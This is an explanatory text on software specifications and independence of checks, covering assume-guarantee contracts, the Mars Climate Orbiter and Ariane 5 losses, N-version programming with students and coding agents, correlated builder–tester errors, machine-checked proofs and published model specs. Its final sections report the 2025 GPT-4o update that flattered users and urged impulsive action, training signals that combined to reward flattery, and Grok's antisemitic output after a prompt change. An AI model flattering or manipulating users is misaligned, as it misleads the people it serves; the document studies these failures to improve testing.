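$$g(1) = 0, \qquad f(g) = 0 - 1 = -1$$

$g$ returns an acceptable answer and $f$ returns a negative one, so the system blames $f$. This is correct, but the caller has also broken the contract, since $g(0) = -1$. The system can't detect this because $f$ never calls $g$ with zero. Blame therefore shows that one side broke the contract, but the other side may have broken it too.

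A software contract assigns blame to code rather than people. *Does blame shifting work?* (Lazarek, King and colleagues, 2020) describes the practical purpose of this blame, at least according to the research literature, as narrowing down the code a programmer has to search for a bug. This is close to the causal sense of responsibility, and it leaves open whether the programmer could have known better or had a duty to. If Boeing's decision of November 2014 had been written as a contract with an automatic check, the check would have blamed Collins's code for the missing alert. It would not have shown that Boeing had tested and accepted that code.

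### Contracts between whole components

Companies that build cars or aircraft from suppliers' parts need contracts for whole components, including components that run continuously. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007) developed a general mathematical model for such contracts. *Compositional Contract Abstraction for System Design* (Benveniste, Nickovic and Henzinger, 2014) describes the aim as letting a company subcontract parts of a system and still be sure that the parts will work together.

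In the version based on sets, a behaviour is one possible history of everything that passes across the component's boundary. A contract is a pair $C = (A, G)$. The assumption $A$ is the set of behaviours in which the surroundings do what the component needs, and the guarantee $G$ is the set in which the component does what it should. A component $M$ is the set of behaviours it can produce. It satisfies the contract if

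$$M \cap A \subseteq G$$

The contract requires a component to meet its guarantee only when the assumption holds. A supplier can therefore make its job easier by assuming more, and if no real environment could meet the assumption, any component satisfies the contract. An integrator, the party that joins the parts, should read a supplier's assumptions at least as carefully as its guarantees.

It simplifies the remaining formulas to write this exemption into the guarantee, by adding to $G$ every behaviour outside $A$. A contract $C'$ then refines $C$ if

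$$A \subseteq A' \quad\text{and}\quad G' \subseteq G$$

A component built to $C'$ can replace one built to $C$, because it tolerates at least as much and promises at least as much. When two components work together, their joint contract is

$$G = G_1 \cap G_2, \qquad A = (A_1 \cap A_2) \cup \neg(G_1 \cap G_2)$$

where $\neg$ means "everything outside". Both guarantees must hold. The surroundings must meet both assumptions, except in behaviours that cannot occur while both components keep their promises. This exception lets one component's guarantee take care of the other's assumption. Benveniste, Caillaud and colleagues (2018), in *Contracts for System Design*, set out the theory at length.

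A hypothetical vehicle has parts from two suppliers. The first part receives the vehicle's speed $v$ in metres per second and outputs $x = 100v$. It is designed for values of $v$ up to 300. The second part rounds $x$ and stores it in a 16-bit format that holds whole numbers up to 32,767, so it is designed for values of $x$ up to that limit.

If the speed stays at or below 300, $x$ is at most 30,000, which satisfies the second part's assumption. The joint contract therefore requires only that the vehicle keep $v \le 300$. The integrator can check this without knowing about 16-bit numbers.

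Suppose the first supplier offers a better part that works up to 400 metres per second. Its contract refines the old one, so the integrator can safely install it in the same vehicle. But at 400 metres per second $x$ would be 40,000, which the second part cannot store. The pair works only up to 327.67 metres per second, and an integrator who relied on the new part's data sheet would overestimate that limit. In a vehicle that reached 1,500 metres per second, the pair would fail even though both suppliers had kept their contracts. The integrator would be at fault for installing the parts in that vehicle.

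An integrator can also work backwards from the contract for the whole system and the existing parts to specify the missing part. *Decomposing Specifications Using the Quotient of Assume-Guarantee Contracts* describes how to calculate the least restrictive specification for that part, which gives its builder as much freedom as possible. This formalizes Parnas's aim, and it would have exposed his unnecessary rule about the order of the rotations.

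Mathematically, the parts fit together if each one satisfies its contract and the surroundings satisfy the joint assumption. In each of the two lost space missions described below, one of those conditions did not hold.

### A correct requirement that nobody checked

The Mars Climate Orbiter was lost on 23 September 1999 as it went into orbit. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), Lockheed Martin Astronautics operated the spacecraft from Denver and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) navigated it. The spacecraft occasionally fired small thrusters to slow its flywheels, and each firing also pushed it slightly off course. Ground software calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators.

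The interface specification required the file to use newton-seconds, but the software that wrote the file used pound-seconds. One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the file would record a push of 44.5 newton-seconds as 10, and the navigation software would treat it as 10 newton-seconds.

The contract was sound, since the navigators assumed exactly what the specification guaranteed, and it is clear which side broke it. But an automatic check on the numbers might easily have missed the error, because 10 can be a reasonable value in either unit. To catch it, somebody had to compare the file with another source, such as the velocity changes that the spacecraft calculated in the correct units and sent to Earth. The navigators did not learn that the spacecraft was sending these until long after launch.

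For the first four months, formatting errors made the thruster data files unusable, so the navigators worked from the contractor's emails about when the thrusters fired. Within about a week of getting usable files in April 1999, they could see that the numbers understated the effect of the firings. But they could directly measure motion only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. They raised the problem by email instead of through the formal reporting system, and nobody resolved it.

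The thrusters were also firing 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. Sunlight pushed unevenly on the spacecraft because its solar array was lopsided. Engineers had dropped a plan to cancel the effect by flipping the spacecraft every day, and nobody told the navigators. Even if the file had been in the right units, the navigators could not have learned from it why the thrusters fired so often.

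The navigators' last course correction aimed for a closest approach of 226 kilometres above Mars. About an hour before arrival, their estimate had fallen as low as 110 kilometres. The spacecraft needed at least 80 kilometres to survive, and later calculations put its actual closest approach at 57.

NASA's board named the wrong units as the root cause and listed eight contributing causes, including poor communication between teams and inadequate verification. The board found no sign that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end, and said the software's developers needed training in why the interface specification mattered. It recommended checking the interface contract by auditing all the data passing between the two organisations. It also wanted the teams to know more about each other's work, so it recommended more face-to-face meetings and a spacecraft expert working alongside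 the navigators.

In the news report *Metric mishap caused loss of NASA orbiter*, JPL's Tom Gavin says that nobody was blaming Lockheed Martin and that the whole process should have caught the error. Boeing, by contrast, later blamed its supplier's software in public.

### An assumption that stayed with the old rocket

The supplier of the inertial reference system that failed on Ariane 5's first flight had followed its specification. The system measures a rocket's orientation and movement, and it was almost the same as the one on Ariane 4. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the software crash to the conversion of a value called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal speed and was too large for a 16-bit whole number.

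Engineers had found seven variables for which such a conversion could fail, and they protected four. They left the other three unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and reasoned that physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep the values small enough. For the horizontal bias, this was true of Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast.

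Project partners at several contractual levels knew of the assumption, because they had agreed which variables to protect. But the board found no direct reference in the code to their reasons, and it concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the requirements for the inertial system. As a result, the limit and the flight path were in separate documents, and nobody had the job of comparing them.

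Simulations of the whole flight gave the partners another chance to find the fault. They planned to connect the real inertial systems to these simulations, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead. The board accepted that their reasons were technically valid, but found that a test with the real system could have detected the failure.

The board came close to recommending contracts. It wanted engineers to identify every implicit assumption in the flight software, check each one against the equipment's restrictions, and include trajectory data in specifications and test requirements. It also called for clear authority and responsibility among the partners. Kroll blamed the loss on functions that each attended to their own part, but the partners made two of the critical decisions together. Joint agreement seems to have been a weak safeguard because it made no single partner responsible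 for reopening those decisions for the new rocket.

### Whether a contract would have saved Ariane 5

Jézéquel and Meyer argued that the real error behind the Ariane 5 crash was reusing a module without a precise specification. They proposed a precondition on the conversion routine, requiring the horizontal bias to be no greater than a stated maximum, and thought this would probably have prevented the crash. A test might have triggered the check, but they relied mainly on reviewers. They thought any competent quality team would have checked that every call met every precondition, and would have seen at once that the Ariane 5 software did not.

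Ken Garlington disagreed in *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997), pointing out that this argument depends on a chain of events. Engineers who believed that an overflow could not happen would still have had to write the precondition correctly. Reviewers with the right expertise would then have had to read it in the code, take it seriously among many others, and have the information to see that it was false. The supplier's reviewers lacked that information because the partners had left the trajectory out of the specification.

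He also found faults in the proposed precondition. In the web version of Jézéquel and Meyer's article, the routine takes a whole number as its input, so the conversion that failed would have happened before the check. The printed version correctly takes a floating-point number. Neither version sets a lower limit, although a large negative number would also overflow. If two experts who knew the cause of the crash could make these mistakes in a one-line contract, the original programmers could have made them too.

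Jézéquel replied that the article was much less ambitious than Garlington supposed. Meyer (2000), in *Interresting thread in comp.lang.eiffel*, wrote that Eiffel alone would not have prevented the bug, and that the article was about the culture of writing contracts.

Garlington's argument about "probably" is the stronger one, because the precondition was on an internal value that the integrator had no reason to look at. As with the invented vehicle, somebody would have had to turn the limit on the stored number into a limit on the rocket's flight and then compare that with the planned trajectory, and a precondition in the code does neither. It would still have been worth writing, because it would have attached the assumption to the module that engineers were about to reuse instead of leaving it in a large pile of documents. Garlington thought that a test of the integrated system would have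 exposed the fault even with the code and reviews unchanged, and the board's simulations after the flight support him.

### Assumptions that nobody thinks of

The engineers on Ariane 4 had at least considered the size of the horizontal bias, but everyone seems to have overlooked another assumption. The specification required the inertial system's processor to shut down after any software exception, on the assumption that a random hardware fault had caused it and the backup would take over. But the backup ran the same software and had failed for the same reason about a twentieth of a second earlier.

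People can write down only the assumptions they have thought of, and mathematical reasoning about contracts can use only what is written. A realistic test, however, can break an assumption that nobody has stated. A good time to look for hidden assumptions is when a component moves to a new setting, because engineers can list what has changed and ask which parts depend on it.

An interface contract is harder to write for a trained model. The limit on the invented vehicle's speed is one number, but a model may depend on its inputs resembling its training data in ways that nobody can list. Its developers can usually guarantee only how often it will be right. Safety standards call for suppliers to record conditions like these as assumptions of use, which helps with the conditions the supplier knows about.

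### Guarantees that nobody needs

A contract also can't show that its guarantee is useful. The routine that crashed aligned the inertial system before launch. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a last-moment stop, which they did once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need this, but the partners kept the routine running after lift-off so that the two rockets would have the same software.

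The inertial system met its specification by shutting down, but the diagnostic data it then sent steered the rocket off course. The board thought the system should have kept sending its best estimate of the rocket's orientation. The shutdown would have passed a check against the written requirement, so only someone who asked what the rocket needed in flight could have objected to it.

The policy and training teams in the flattery case could make the same kind of mistake. They might agree that raters must find flattery in fewer than one answer in a hundred, and the training team might meet that target honestly. But the target would not protect users if the raters like generous praise and don't count it as flattery.

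## Do independent implementers of one specification check each other?

Ariane 5's backup inertial system failed because it ran the same software as the main one. Having a second team write the backup's software from the same specification, without seeing the first team's code, might not have prevented the failure. The requirements left out the rocket's trajectory, so both teams might have assumed that the horizontal bias would stay small. Two competent teams otherwise seem unlikely to make the same mistake, and if their programs disagreed, at least one would have to be wrong.

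### Agreement as a check

In N-version programming, several teams write complete versions of a program from one specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority's output. Chen and Avizienis proposed this in 1978, by analogy with duplicate hardware. Suppose that each of three versions fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, and that they fail independently, meaning that one version's failure makes the others no more likely to fail. The vote goes wrong when at least two fail, which happens with probability

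$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

If each version fails once in a thousand inputs, the vote goes wrong about three times in a million.

By the mid-1980s, engineers were relying on this idea. The Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways ran two signalling programs around Gothenburg and turned the lights red when they disagreed. Some engineers also proposed testing programs by running two versions on a huge number of inputs and treating every matching output as correct. This would be convenient for an organisation that splits specification from implementation, because nobody would have to work out the right answers.

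### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson gave one specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, and told them not to discuss it. Each program had to read simulated radar data, evaluate 15 mostly geometric conditions, such as whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile.

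Each student received 15 worked examples, and each program then had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson ran the finished programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a reference program that earlier researchers had tested on several million cases. They counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs for an input differed from the reference program's.

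Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. Every shared fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved students from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer in the group shared several faults with other students.

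Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is valid in exact mathematics, but everyone had to use a supplied function, REALCOMPARE, that compared numbers to only six significant digits. As a result, the two methods gave different answers in borderline cases. Other students checked for only one of the two angles that indicate that three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier research team ran into ambiguities, and they did not blame it for either fault.

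Voting still helped. The average program failed on about 700 inputs in a million, and the average group of three failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, a group of three would have failed on only about one, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the group's failure rate by a factor of about 40.

### The dispute over what it showed

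Avizienis and three of his former students objected to Knight and Leveson's experiment in several papers, which *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* quotes at length. The critics called the student programmers' process casual, the problem small and 200 acceptance tests too few. They conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. In their own study at UCLA, six teams used six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

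Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults can't establish independence. Some of their students' programs failed on the same inputs because of seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of the code. They found no sign that the UCLA team had tested for independence. A NASA-led group did test for it in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, using 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, that group reached the same conclusion they did.

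Another objection was that the word "failure" covers cases where two programs fail in different ways, and a voter can then detect that no two outputs match and raise an alarm. That would be enough for a railway that can turn its signals red, but not for a system that must keep working. The objection has little force here because the interceptor program's outputs are all yes-or-no answers, so two programs that get the same output wrong must agree. Voting on each of the 241 outputs separately gave the same results.

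The two sides also disagreed about how much a specification should contain. UCLA's was 64 pages and prescribed many of the algorithms, and Knight and Leveson argued that this left little room for the programs to differ. A detailed specification gives implementers fewer chances to misread it, but they will all copy any mistake it contains. A short one gives them more freedom to find different solutions, but also more decisions to get wrong. The short one is better if the specification's author wants the implementers to check the specification as well as one another.

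Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for this program, not that N-version programming was useless. The critics' conjecture about better processes doesn't contradict the measured result. More experiments wouldn't settle whether independence holds for the most critical systems. US regulators in practice accept no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and testing a single system for a billion hours would take more than 100,000 years. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

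### The same specification, forty years later

Hiring 27 programmers is expensive, but a coding agent can write another version for very little. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, June 2026) repeated the experiment with agents, using the original specification. It tested 69 configurations, combining five agent systems, including Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, with 23 models and three programming languages. Each configuration was asked for one program. Of the 69, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 acceptance tests, and 12 of the other 21 did not produce the required program at all.

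Of the 48 programs, 27 made no errors in a million tests. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115.36 expected if they had failed independently. Using a different language or agent often didn't change which inputs a program failed on. Of the 146 pairs in which the programs were written in different languages and both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

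Ron and colleagues then simulated a vote in every possible group of three programs. The mean number of failures fell from 387.44 for a single program to 130.99 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 groups never failed. They consider this strong evidence that N-version programming with agents is useful.

The averages make voting look more effective against the shared fault than it was. One program failed 10,469 times, more than half of all failures by individual programs, and two correct programs can easily outvote it. The published totals fit exactly if 18 of the 48 programs failed together on the same 419 inputs and another two programs failed together on ten more. If so, a program picked at random has a 37.5% chance of being one of the 18, while a random group of three has a 31% chance of containing at least two of them and getting all 419 wrong. If more than half of the programs had shared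 the fault, voting would have made failure on those inputs more likely.

### A wrong circle and an ambiguous angle

Most of the faulty programs made the same mistake in two of the 15 conditions, which test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The answer depends on the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

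For example, the smallest circle that contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) has its centre at (5, 0) and a radius of 5. The circle through all three points has a radius of 13. If the specification gives a radius of 6, the points fit, but the faulty programs report that they don't. Nothing in the specification suggests using the circle through the points, so this was an implementation error.

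Two other conditions exposed a real ambiguity. They are met when three points form an angle less than $\pi - \varepsilon$ or greater than $\pi + \varepsilon$, for a given margin $\varepsilon$. An angle can be measured clockwise or anticlockwise, and the specification's glossary allows either direction. The choice makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but the programs also have to use REALCOMPARE.

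Suppose $\pi - \varepsilon$ is 0.1015 and the angle is 0.101498. The condition requires the angle to be smaller, and to six significant digits it is. Measured the other way round, the angle is about 6.181687 and must exceed $\pi + \varepsilon$, about 6.181685. The two values are equal to six significant digits, so the condition is not met. Some of the programs written with Gemini 3.1 Pro measured the angle this way and disagreed with the reference program.

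Ron and colleagues' abstract traces many of the shared failures to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification, and their conclusion refers to specification weaknesses. Their own analysis of the faults supports "hard" much better than "ambiguous". The difference determines who has to act. The agents that chose the wrong circle made an error, although the specification's author might help by adding an example. Those that measured the angle the other way did something the specification allowed. The reference program embodies one of the two readings, so only someone with authority over the specification can settle which is right.

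Knight and Leveson's students who used cosines seem similar, but the specification had not offered them that choice. Disagreement between versions is therefore useful even when it doesn't identify the faulty version, because it shows the author where to look. This is one reason to want several implementations of an open standard.

These results come from a single specification and one program per configuration. The specification has been public since 1986, so some of the models may have seen it, or solutions to it, in training. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, ran a broader test with 224 programming-contest problems, 12 models and five languages. Voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved completely from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had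 failed independently, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from one model. Switching to another model helped, but prompting a model to find an unconventional solution made almost no difference. Nogueira and colleagues chose problems that were neither very easy nor very hard and discarded programs that failed basic tests, so their percentages don't describe everyday coding. Their models, like those of Ron and colleagues, are no longer the newest.

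### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

Some of Knight and Leveson's students were 3,000 miles apart, so copying can't explain why they failed together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already offered a different explanation. Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input $x$. If two teams work without any contact, both of their versions fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, this is

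$$E[\theta^2] = E[\theta]^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

Simple independence predicts only $E[\theta]^2$. The extra term is the variance in difficulty, and it disappears only if every input is equally hard.

The same reasoning applies to a builder and a tester. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), $b(x)$ is the probability that the builder makes an error when handling situation $x$, and $t(x)$ is the probability that the tester misses that error. If the two work separately, an error gets past both with probability $b(x)\,t(x)$, so the average escape probability is $E[bt]$. The covariance of $b$ and $t$, which is positive when both tend to be high in the same situations, is defined as

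$$\mathrm{Cov}(b,t) = E[bt] - E[b]\,E[t]$$

Rearranging this gives

$$P_{\text{escape}} = E[b]\,E[t] + \mathrm{Cov}(b,t)$$

Suppose that 90% of inputs are easy and 10% are hard:

| | Easy inputs | Hard inputs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builder makes an error, $b$ | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.059 |
| Tester misses it, $t$ | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0.125 |
| Error escapes, $bt$ | 0.0005 | 0.4 | 0.04045 |

In this example, 4.0% of cases contain an undetected error. A manager who knew only the two averages would multiply 0.059 by 0.125 and expect 0.74%, less than a fifth of the true rate. The covariance accounts for the difference. About 99% of the undetected errors are on hard inputs.

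The tester in this example misses 12.5% of errors planted evenly across all inputs, but about 69% of the errors the builder makes. Ghanem proposes measuring this difference directly, by dividing the rate at which a tester misses the builder's own errors by the rate at which it misses errors from an independent source. A ratio above one means that the builder and tester tend to fail together.

The kinds of input on which a tester does well also matter. Another tester might miss 5% of errors on hard inputs and about 13.3% on easy ones. The average miss rate is still 12.5%, but only 0.37% of cases contain an undetected error, half the rate expected under independence. A good choice of tester is therefore one who does well where the builder does badly, which can't be judged from an overall score.

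### Separate organisations that use the same model

Industry usually tries to make checkers independent through the way it organises them. IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation, defines three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the checkers form their own view of the system and did not help build it. Managerial independence means a separate organisation decides what to check and how. Financial independence means the developer doesn't control the checkers' budget. According to Ghanem, verification and validation counts as independent under the standard only if the organisation doing it has all three.

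These rules protect checkers from pressure to deliver on time, which also matters for independent safety advisers. But two organisations could satisfy all three conditions and still use the same AI model, one to write the code and the other to test it. Their staff would be independent, but the code and tests would come from a model with the same training and might reflect the same misunderstandings. Using models from different vendors may not fully solve this, since vendors train on much of the same public code and sometimes build on the same base models.

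The central claim, which Ghanem presents as a hypothesis, is that a builder and a tester drawn from the same model will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, especially on errors of meaning rather than form. Ron and colleagues and Nogueira and colleagues compared builders with other builders, so their results are consistent with this claim but don't test it. Nobody has yet measured shared failure across models that build, defend and attack the same software. The claim that a vendor's name is a poor guide to independence is also a hypothesis.

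It is unclear whether more capable models will make more independent errors. Ghanem cites research by Shashwat Goel and colleagues, who found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. In the experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, although repeated attempts by the same model still tended to fail together. The two studies used different tasks, so both findings may be right, but an organisation can't assume that upgrading its coding agent and its testing agent will make their errors more independent.

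A human reviewer brings different training and experience, but can lose that advantage by reading the model's answer first. Ghanem also hypothesises that reviewers will share fewer of the model's errors if they record their own judgement before seeing its answer, which would be easy to try.

### What a machine-checked proof settles

A proof checker avoids most of these difficulties. A proof here is a chain of logical steps showing that a program has a stated property, and the checker is a small program that tests each step against fixed rules. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that a model can safely write such proofs even if it sometimes produces nonsense, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and make the model try again. The same model can therefore write both the code and the proof. In Ghanem's terms, the checker's miss rate for the stated property is close to zero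 on both hard and easy inputs, so the checker has almost no errors that could correlate with the builder's.

Formally verifying software used to require years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it large numbers of generated inputs. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). That is too much for anyone to read, but a proof checker can verify the proofs without a person reading them.

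The proofs for the 123 verified libraries are limited in scope. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 entry points, the places where a test passes data into a library. They show that for inputs smaller than 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. They rely on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, they cover every possible input, whereas random tests cover only a sample.

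A program can exit normally and still give the wrong answer. The interceptor programs that used the wrong circle did this, so a proof that they never crashed would not have exposed the fault. Microsoft aims to prove more for SymCrypt, the cryptographic software used in Windows and Azure. *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains that Microsoft's engineers prove that the code computes what formal specifications derived from published standards require.

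A formal specification for the interceptor's circle could be short. Three points $p_1, p_2, p_3$ fit inside a circle of radius $r$ if there is a centre $c$ for which

$$|p_1 - c| \le r, \qquad |p_2 - c| \le r, \qquad |p_3 - c| \le r$$

Rounding aside, no valid proof could show that the faulty programs meet this requirement, because the centre (5, 0) works for a radius of 6 in the earlier example. Whoever wrote the formal version would also have to choose a direction and a rounding rule for the ambiguous angle, which would reveal the ambiguity before anyone wrote the code.

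The checker cannot compare a formal property with the English sentence it formalizes or the need behind that sentence. In Jackson and Zave's notation, a proof can establish $M, P \vdash S$, that the program on its machine meets the specification. The proof does not show whether the domain assumptions are true or whether the specification serves the requirement. For example, a proof that Ariane 5's inertial system shut down as required would have been valid.

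Ghanem concludes that authority over the specification has to stay with the people the system is for. The argument is that they are entitled to decide what the system should do, and it doesn't assume they will always decide well. This matters particularly with coding agents, because an agent that misunderstands a request can write the same mistake into both the formal property and the code, and the checker will accept the result. The person who made the request can't review millions of lines of proof, but the property may be short enough to read, and reviewing it carefully would do the most good.

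## Who can tell whether a trained model follows its published specification?

Anyone can compare a model's behavior with its published specification, but only the developer can see how it trained the model. A model spec is a developer's document describing how its AI model should behave, and a few developers publish theirs. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published versions of its Model Spec since 2024, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Some of the behavior developers want to rule out, such as flattery, has no formal definition. They write those rules in ordinary language, and a proof checker can't determine whether a model follows them.

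### An interface with many authors

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as "an interface, not an implementation". In the Spec, OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants but omits the training recipe, which may change when the desired behaviour does not. Parnas hid changeable details behind interfaces for the same reason. The Spec's intended readers are mainly people rather than models.

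At OpenAI, the people who write the Spec and the people who train the models are less separate than the policy and training teams in the flattery example. Anyone at the company can comment on the Spec or propose a change. Dozens of people have written parts of it, and many more from research, engineering, safety, policy, legal and other functions have commented. A broad group from these functions approves each update. The Spec usually describes behaviour at most about three months ahead of the current models, so its writers have to know what the training staff are working on.

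This is OpenAI's own account, but it is evidence against a clean split between specification authors and implementers, at least at OpenAI. The company involves so many people because nobody can keep track of all the behaviours, the training process and the consequences. A wide group is probably more likely to notice a bad rule, but it is less clear who would be accountable for one, as with the partners' joint decisions on Ariane 5.

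OpenAI gives four reasons why its models still depart from the Spec:

- Training may not have caught up with a recent change to the text.
- Training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the text.
- Users create more situations than any training process can cover.
- A model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in new situations.

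A model that gives the right answers for unintended reasons is especially hard to detect from outside. For example, a model might learn to criticise weak student essays only because essays in its training data usually received criticism. It would pass every test that used weak essays but still praise a weak business plan.

OpenAI treats accidentally taught behaviour as a serious bug, and fixes it by changing either the model or the Spec. Changing the Spec is sensible if the rule was bad, but it can also remove a mismatch without changing the model. An outsider needs the earlier text to notice this, and can compare versions because OpenAI has open-sourced the Spec and revises it in public.

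Anthropic uses its constitution more directly in training. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic trains its models against the document's principles to give them traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. In constitutional AI, a method Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model uses written principles to criticise and compare answers, and its judgements are used in training. A sentence in the constitution can therefore affect the model without a training team first turning it into instructions for human raters. Whoever writes that sentence is doing part of the implementer's work, although an AI still interprets the sentence in each case.

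OpenAI's practice is closer to this than the word "interface" suggests. Its deliberative alignment technique teaches a model to reason from the text of its rules. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) groups it with constitutional AI as a method in which written principles directly shape the training signal. The two documents differ more in content. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A tester can sometimes catch a broken rule in a single answer, but needs many answers to judge a trait such as open-mindedness.

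### A published rule without a test

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec, which was already published, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update came to be released.

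The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 3 points more than a flattering one, and each of two new signals gives the flattering answer 2 points more. Adding either signal alone leaves the honest answer ahead by 1 point:

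$$3 - 2 = 1, \qquad 3 - 2 - 2 = -1$$

Adding both puts it behind by 1, so training now favours flattery. A team that tested each signal separately would have approved both.

OpenAI tested the combined model, and its automated evaluations generally looked good, as did an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were working on related problems such as emotional reliance. But none of the evaluations it used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the favourable test results, and it decided to launch the model.

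The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward signal because both relied on users' approval as evidence of quality. If users like flattery, training on the signal will make the model more flattering, and the model will then do better on the test. Ghanem's formula for a builder and tester who fail on the same cases applies here, even though the builder was a training process and the testers were users.

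By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI said that the launch was the wrong call and that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. It did not attribute the failure to the way it divides work between teams. It had the duty and the authority to stop a sycophantic model, but it lacked a test that would have provided evidence to support its testers' unease. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and to let qualitative evidence of behaviour problems block a launch, even when the A/B tests look good.

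### A change that bypassed training

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made frequent antisemitic comments. Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, attributes this to an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt. (Chan works at GovAI, a research organisation that studies the governance of AI.)

If that is right, xAI needed a different safeguard from OpenAI. OpenAI reviewed the GPT-4o update, but the review lacked the right test. A new system prompt can change a chatbot's behaviour within minutes and without any training, which is why OpenAI used one for its Sunday-night repair. Even a thorough evaluation of Grok in June could not have covered a prompt written in July. The developer must control who can edit the prompt and must retest the chatbot after each edit.

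Chan notes that xAI's risk management framework of 20 August 2025, a month after the incident, described no measures to prevent unauthorized changes to the prompt. He also suggests that hardware could one day produce a signed record of the prompt in use, which outsiders could compare with the published prompt. Users would still need a specification to judge the prompt by, and according to Chan, only OpenAI and Anthropic have published model specs.

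### OpenAI's own test of the whole document

Nearly a year after the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI published a test that covered much more than sycophancy. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 short conversations that test 225 clauses of the Model Spec. In one, a developer has told the model to always answer with just a single haiku, and a user asks for three romantic haikus to choose from. The model should write only one, because a developer's instruction outranks a user's.

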